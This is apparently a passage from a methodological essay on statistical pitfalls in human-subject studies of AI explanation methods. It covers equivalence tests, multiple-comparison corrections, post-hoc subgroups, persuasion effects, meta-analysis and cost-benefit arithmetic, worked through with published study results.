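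The 90% interval for the difference between feature visualizations and photographs runs from −3.1 to 5.1 points. The two fail an equivalence test with a margin of 3 points and narrowly fail one with a margin of 5. They pass with a margin of 6, but that is almost as large as the benefit of having reference images at all. If the two were truly equal, a study would need about 300 people per condition, six times as many as Zimmermann and colleagues had, for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 3 points. At $1.95 each, the participants in both conditions would cost about $1,160.

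Zimmermann and colleagues correctly state in their abstract that they found no evidence of better causal understanding with feature visualizations. But their data are not enough to support their conclusion that the method provides no more causal understanding than simpler methods do.

Borowski and colleagues compared ten experts with 13 lay people and got a p-value of 0.44, which corresponds to a difference of about a third of a standard deviation between the groups. The confidence interval runs from 1.2 standard deviations in favor of one group to 0.55 in favor of the other. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 5 points, one group could be 6 points better than the other. The study found no sign that expertise matters, but it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

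### Comparing two gains

A claim that experts benefit more from a tool than novices needs a confidence interval for the difference between the two gains. It isn't enough that the gain is significant for experts and not for novices. If experts gain 6 ± 5 points and novices gain 4 ± 5, only the experts' gain is significant, but the difference between the gains is 2 ± 7 points, an interval that includes zero.

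In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, training images beat GradCAM by 8.7 points among experts and 3.5 among lay people. The difference between these two leads is 5.2 points, with a standard error of √(4.07² + 1.77²) = 4.4 points and an interval from about −5 to 16. So the study can't show whether the choice between these tools matters more for experts.

Another comparison from the same study is clearer. Compared with no explanation, training images raised lay people's accuracy by 3.6 points on everyday images and lowered it by 4.5 points on dog breeds. Neither effect is clear on its own, but the difference between them is 8.2 ± 6.5 points, which is fairly good evidence that the value of training images depends on the subject matter.

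Borowski and colleagues tested whether the advantage of photographs over feature visualizations differed between experts and lay people, and got a p-value of 0.53. The p-value alone is not very informative, but the paper also gives the F statistics, from which we can calculate an interval for the difference. For a test like this, F is the square of the ratio of the estimate to its standard error.

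- For the average advantage of photographs, F was 230.2, so the advantage was √230.2 = 15.2 standard errors.
- For the difference in advantage between the groups, F was 0.4, so the difference was √0.4 = 0.63 standard errors.
- The second standard error is twice the first, because it belongs to a difference between two group averages and not to their mean.

The difference between the groups was 0.63 × 2/15.2, or about 8% of the average advantage, with an interval from −19% to 36%. The study was large enough to show that, although experts and lay people may benefit somewhat differently from photographs, the difference is hardly enough to change which tool is better.

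Most studies are too small to compare gains. Detecting a 5-point difference between two gains takes four times as many people as detecting a single 5-point gain, because there are twice as many groups and each must be twice as large.

### Counting the comparisons

With five conditions, there are ten pairs to compare. If all five are equally good and researchers test every pair at the 5% level, they have about a 29% chance of finding at least one significant difference. (Ten independent tests would give 40%, but these pairs share groups.)

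Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% or less. Researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest. For ten tests, they compare the smallest with 5%/10, the next with 5%/9, and so on. They stop at the first p-value above its threshold and count that result and all the remaining ones as not significant.

The table applies this to the five groups of lay people who judged everyday images for Nguyen and colleagues, with p-values from Welch's test.

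| Training images compared with | Lead | p-value | Holm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salient-object map | 4.0 points | 0.018 | 0.0050 |
| No explanation | 3.6 points | 0.050 | 0.0056 |
| GradCAM | 3.5 points | 0.053 | 0.0063 |
| Extremal perturbation | 2.2 points | 0.16 | 0.0071 |

The other six pairs all have p-values above 0.3. The smallest p-value already misses its threshold, so no difference is significant after the correction. If the researchers had planned to compare only training images with the other four conditions, the first threshold would have been 0.0125, and 0.018 would still have missed it. Training images had the highest average of the five, which is some evidence in their favor, but confirming the lead would take a new study.

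The occlusion study also had five conditions. Participants did better with feature visualizations than with no reference images, by 2.8 standard errors (p ≈ 0.005). This p-value is so close to the first Holm threshold that whether it passes depends on how the published figures were rounded. A single test of whether reference images of any kind help gives a firmer answer. The four groups with references averaged about 6.5 points higher than the group without them, with a margin of error of 3.6 points (p < 0.001). For the 18 units tested, this benefit would remain statistically significant after a correction for ten comparisons.

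### Subgroups found afterwards

When a tool shows no overall benefit, researchers often look for a type of item or person it did help. Rong, Qian and colleagues (2023) did this in *I-CEE*, which tests a method that selects training images to show people, together with heatmaps. The method models which visual concepts a person already uses, then picks images that should correct that person's mistakes about the classifier. Fifty people studied 20 images selected by I-CEE, and another 50 studied 20 selected by Bayesian Teaching, an older method that doesn't model differences between users. Everyone then predicted the classifier's label for 15 new images. They did this once for road signs and once for birds, with four classes each time.

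On road signs, the I-CEE group was 11.5 points more accurate (p = 0.007). The difference remains significant under Holm's correction for two datasets, where the first threshold is 0.025. The likely reason is that the images selected by Bayesian Teaching showed the important features of only two of the four classes, according to Rong and colleagues.

On birds, the two groups had similar accuracy. Rong and colleagues then looked at the six images that the classifier had mislabeled. On these, the I-CEE group was right 46.3% of the time and the other group 40.3%. They conclude that I-CEE helps people predict a classifier's mistakes, but report no test for this subgroup. The percentages match 139 and 121 right answers out of 300. Even if the answers were independent, the gain would be 6 ± 8 points.

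If two groups have the same overall accuracy, a gain for one group on some items means a loss on the rest. If the two groups here had exactly the same accuracy over all 15 birds, the I-CEE group must have been 4 points worse on the nine that the classifier labeled correctly. The classifier is right on 81% of birds from these four species, so on an ordinary mix of these birds I-CEE would then lower accuracy by about 2 points.

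The researchers had good reason to examine the classifier's mistakes, but they could also have looked at each species separately, or at people with and without experience of AI. With enough subgroups, one will usually look promising, so the result is best treated as a hypothesis for a new study. If the true gain on mislabeled birds is 6 points, a study that showed each participant 15 such birds would need about 120 people per group for 80% power, assuming an intraclass correlation of 0.05.

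### Gains from agreeing with the model

Explanations can also raise accuracy without improving anyone's judgment. Suppose people decide whether to accept a classifier's labels. Without an explanation, they accept 85% of the right labels and 40% of the wrong ones. With an explanation, they find the classifier more convincing and accept 95% of the right labels and 50% of the wrong ones. They are no better at telling right labels from wrong ones, because the gap is 45 points in both cases. But their accuracy rises if the classifier is right more than half the time.

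| Classifier is right on | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of items | 80% | 86% | 6 points |
| 50% of items | 72.5% | 72.5% | 0 |
| 30% of items | 67.5% | 63.5% | −4 points |

If the classifier is right on a share *a* of the items, and people accept *d* points more of both the right and the wrong labels, accuracy changes by (2*a* − 1) × *d*. Almost any persuasive explanation will therefore look helpful in a study with a good classifier. Readers can check for this if the paper reports accuracy separately for right and wrong labels, as Nguyen and colleagues do. The next table shows their results for ordinary photographs, half of which were labeled correctly.

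| Images and explanation | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday, none | 85.6% | 39.2% | 46 points |
| Everyday, GradCAM | 89.1% | 40.6% | 49 points |
| Everyday, training images | 89.3% | 36.7% | 53 points |
| Dogs, none | 75.1% | 58.3% | 17 points |
| Dogs, GradCAM | 77.9% | 60.5% | 17 points |
| Dogs, training images | 79.6% | 67.0% | 13 points |

On everyday images, people shown training images accepted more of the right labels and fewer of the wrong ones, as they should if the explanation is useful. On dog images, they accepted more of both, and the increase was larger for wrong labels. But the change in the gap between the two acceptance rates has a margin of error of at least 9 points in each case, so the study can't establish that training images improved or harmed people's judgment.

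An explanation can also change the kinds of errors people make without significantly changing their accuracy. Carton and colleagues found no significant effect on accuracy when they highlighted the words that a classifier identified as toxic. But among people who didn't see the classifier's prediction, highlights increased the share of comments rated less toxic than they really were from 27.6% to 35.3% (p = 0.004), and reduced the share rated too toxic from 17.9% to 13.3% (p = 0.034). The classifier often highlights nothing in comments it classifies as harmless, which may have reassured people. The increase in underrated comments is a problem for moderators who worry about missing abuse.

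### Pooling several studies

If several small studies address the same question, an average of their results is more precise than any one of them. A meta-analysis usually weights each result by 1 divided by its squared standard error, so precise studies count more. It should include only studies that made the same kind of comparison.

The table collects seven results from six studies in which both groups saw the model's advice and only one saw an explanation. The figures for the two fraud studies are averages over the three real explanation methods and assume that all answers are independent. The margin for Carton and colleagues comes from their power analysis, and the estimate for the 2024 melanoma study assumes that individual changes varied as much as in the 2025 study.

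| Study | Gain from the explanation |
|---|---|
| Carton and colleagues, toxic comments | −0.1 ± 3.5 points |
| Nguyen and colleagues, GradCAM, everyday images | 0.1 ± 4.1 points |
| Nguyen and colleagues, GradCAM, dogs | −1.2 ± 5.0 points |
| Jesus and colleagues, fraud | 7.3 ± 7.6 points |
| Amarasinghe and colleagues, fraud | −0.2 ± 3.9 points |
| Melanoma study of 2024 | 0.9 ± 1.7 points |
| Melanoma study of 2025 | 2.8 ± 2.2 points |
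| Weighted average | 1.2 ± 1.1 points |

The average gain is about 1 point and is barely distinguishable from zero. The calculation assumes that explanations have the same true effect in every study, which is unlikely for tasks as different as fraud review and skin cancer diagnosis. A random-effects model, which lets the true gain vary between studies, gives 1.1 ± 1.3 points.

The two melanoma studies get two thirds of the weight in the pooled average because they tested the same people with and without explanations. Excluding these studies, the average benefit is 0.3 ± 2.0 points. The pooled figure is therefore mainly evidence about dermatologists. For the other tasks, the results show only that an average benefit of more than about 2 points is unlikely.

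These seven results are also weaker evidence than a systematic search would provide, because they were chosen for being at hand. In a systematic search, researchers set the rules for inclusion before they look at any results. Even then, they can miss unpublished studies that found no benefit, which makes the average too high. And an average near zero doesn't rule out large gains on particular tasks. For example, GradCAM raised people's accuracy by 21 points when they had to learn that a classifier of huskies and wolves relied on the background.

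### Real but too small to matter

A real gain can be too small to matter. Suppose the smallest gain that would matter is 3 points, and a very large study finds a gain of 1.0 ± 0.6 points. That gain is significantly greater than zero but also significantly smaller than 3 points. With 50 people per condition, the occlusion study had a margin of about 5 points, so a margin of 0.6 points would take roughly 3,500 people per condition. Most studies can't show that a gain is too small to matter, because their intervals include both zero and gains that would be useful.

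Dividing the extra time per decision by the gain in accuracy gives the extra time needed for each additional right answer. In the occlusion study, participants with reference images took up to about 5 seconds longer per trial. At 5 seconds per trial, 100 trials take 500 extra seconds and produce 7 more right answers, or about 70 seconds for each. If the true gain is only 2 points, the lower end of its interval, each additional right answer takes more than 4 minutes.

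By the same calculation, a small gain can be worth paying for when mistakes are expensive. If an explanation takes 20 seconds of a dermatologist's time at $240 an hour, it costs $1.33 per case. With the 2.8-point gain of the 2025 melanoma study, each additional correct diagnosis would cost about $48. At the lower end of the interval, 0.6 points, it would cost about $220, which is still cheap compared with missing a melanoma. But that gain is in balanced accuracy, which gives melanomas and harmless cases equal weight. In a clinic where most cases are harmless, the gain in correct diagnoses could be larger or smaller, depending on which kind of case improved.

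A tool that saves time can also be useful, even if it doesn't improve accuracy. When Carton and colleagues added highlights to the classifier's predictions, accuracy stayed the same, but the average time per comment fell from 11.9 to 10.0 seconds (p = 0.03). For a moderator who already sees the predictions, this would save about half an hour per 1,000 comments. However, people who saw neither predictions nor highlights took only 10.2 seconds and were at least as accurate, so a platform could save nearly as much time by removing the predictions.
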